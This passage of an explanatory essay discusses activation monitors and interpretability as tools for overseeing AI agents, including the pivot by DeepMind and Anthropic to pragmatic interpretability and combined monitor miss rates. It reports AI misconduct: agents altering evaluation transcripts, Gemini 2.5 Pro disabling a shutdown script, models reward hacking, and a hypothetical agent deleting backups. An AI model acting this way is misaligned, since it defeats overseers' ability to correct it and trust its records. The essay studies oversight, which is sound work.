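All of the language-model plans described so far were short. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* cites earlier research in which a single activation carried information about tokens several positions ahead. That range would cover the rest of a command the agent has begun to write. A deletion at the end of a long overnight task may be tens of thousands of tokens away, and none of these results shows that a model represents an action that far ahead in a readable form.

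An agent with a long plan may not need to keep every step in its current activations, because it can write a to-do list and look back at it. For such plans, the administrator may learn more from the list, even if it is imperfect, than from any single activation.

Some plans also don't exist yet. If the server agent will consider the backups only after finding that compressing the logs has freed too little space, its activations at nine in the evening may contain nothing about what it will do at eleven. The administrator could still learn something by showing a copy of the agent an almost full disk and reading its activations then. But she would have to think of that circumstance in advance, and if she can run a copy, she can watch what it does instead.

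An activation monitor could be most useful just before an action. By then the agent has its latest observation, and the action is only a short way ahead, like the rhyming word at the end of a line of verse. The monitor's warning will come in time if the software holds each risky command until it has been checked. Overseers can already see a proposed deletion in the command, so the monitor is most valuable when it reveals something the command doesn't, such as that the agent treats the backup as the only copy.

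Most overseers can't read activations, because they use a model that runs on its developer's computers. Outside investigators can have the same problem. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from transcripts when they investigated OpenAI's July incident. They could not query the main model, and METR found that its agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations would have been independent evidence, but someone would have had to record them at the time or keep the model available.

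### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain a neural network completely, which would in principle let them rule out hidden plans. A tool that finds only some plans can't do this, because its output is the same whether it missed a plan or there was none to find.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this ambition. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that nearly complete explanations still seem far out of reach, whereas partial understanding has already been useful. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few concepts from a large learned list. They measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and later regretted this because nobody knew what a given error meant for any practical task. The same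 caution applies to the FVE of a natural language autoencoder.

The team learned more about sparse autoencoders when it tried to use them for specific tasks. Nanda (2025) explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simple probes and direct edits to activations did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

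An overseer could divide the work in the same way. If the administrator specifically fears that the agent will delete backups, a probe trained to detect that plan is likely to need less compute than a verbalizer and be easier to test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has an interest in the result. An open-ended description is more promising for dangers that nobody has named, because a probe of this kind can't warn of them.

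DeepMind's researchers also recommend trying simpler methods before reading activations. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they had found the cause and changed the behaviour without reading its activations.

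Such shortcuts may become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. But the existing internal tools aren't ready to replace these shortcuts. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's judgement that most of the tools struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought, all of which overseers have to deal with.

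Some researchers think the change of direction is a mistake. One critic replied to the post that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, so demanding early practical results will steer people away from them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that this might be true and want part of the field to continue basic research, but they argue that too many researchers already prefer it.

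Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic also needs to explain past incidents and catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

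Monitors that read a model's activations can still be worth having as a second check. Suppose a monitor that reads the server agent's written reasoning misses 30 per cent of harmful deletions, and another that reads its activations misses 40 per cent. If their failures are independent, only 12 per cent of harmful deletions will get past both. If the activation monitor misses every deletion that the other misses, the two together will still miss 30 per cent. An employer can estimate the combined miss rate by staging harmful deletions on a copy of the server and counting how many get past both.
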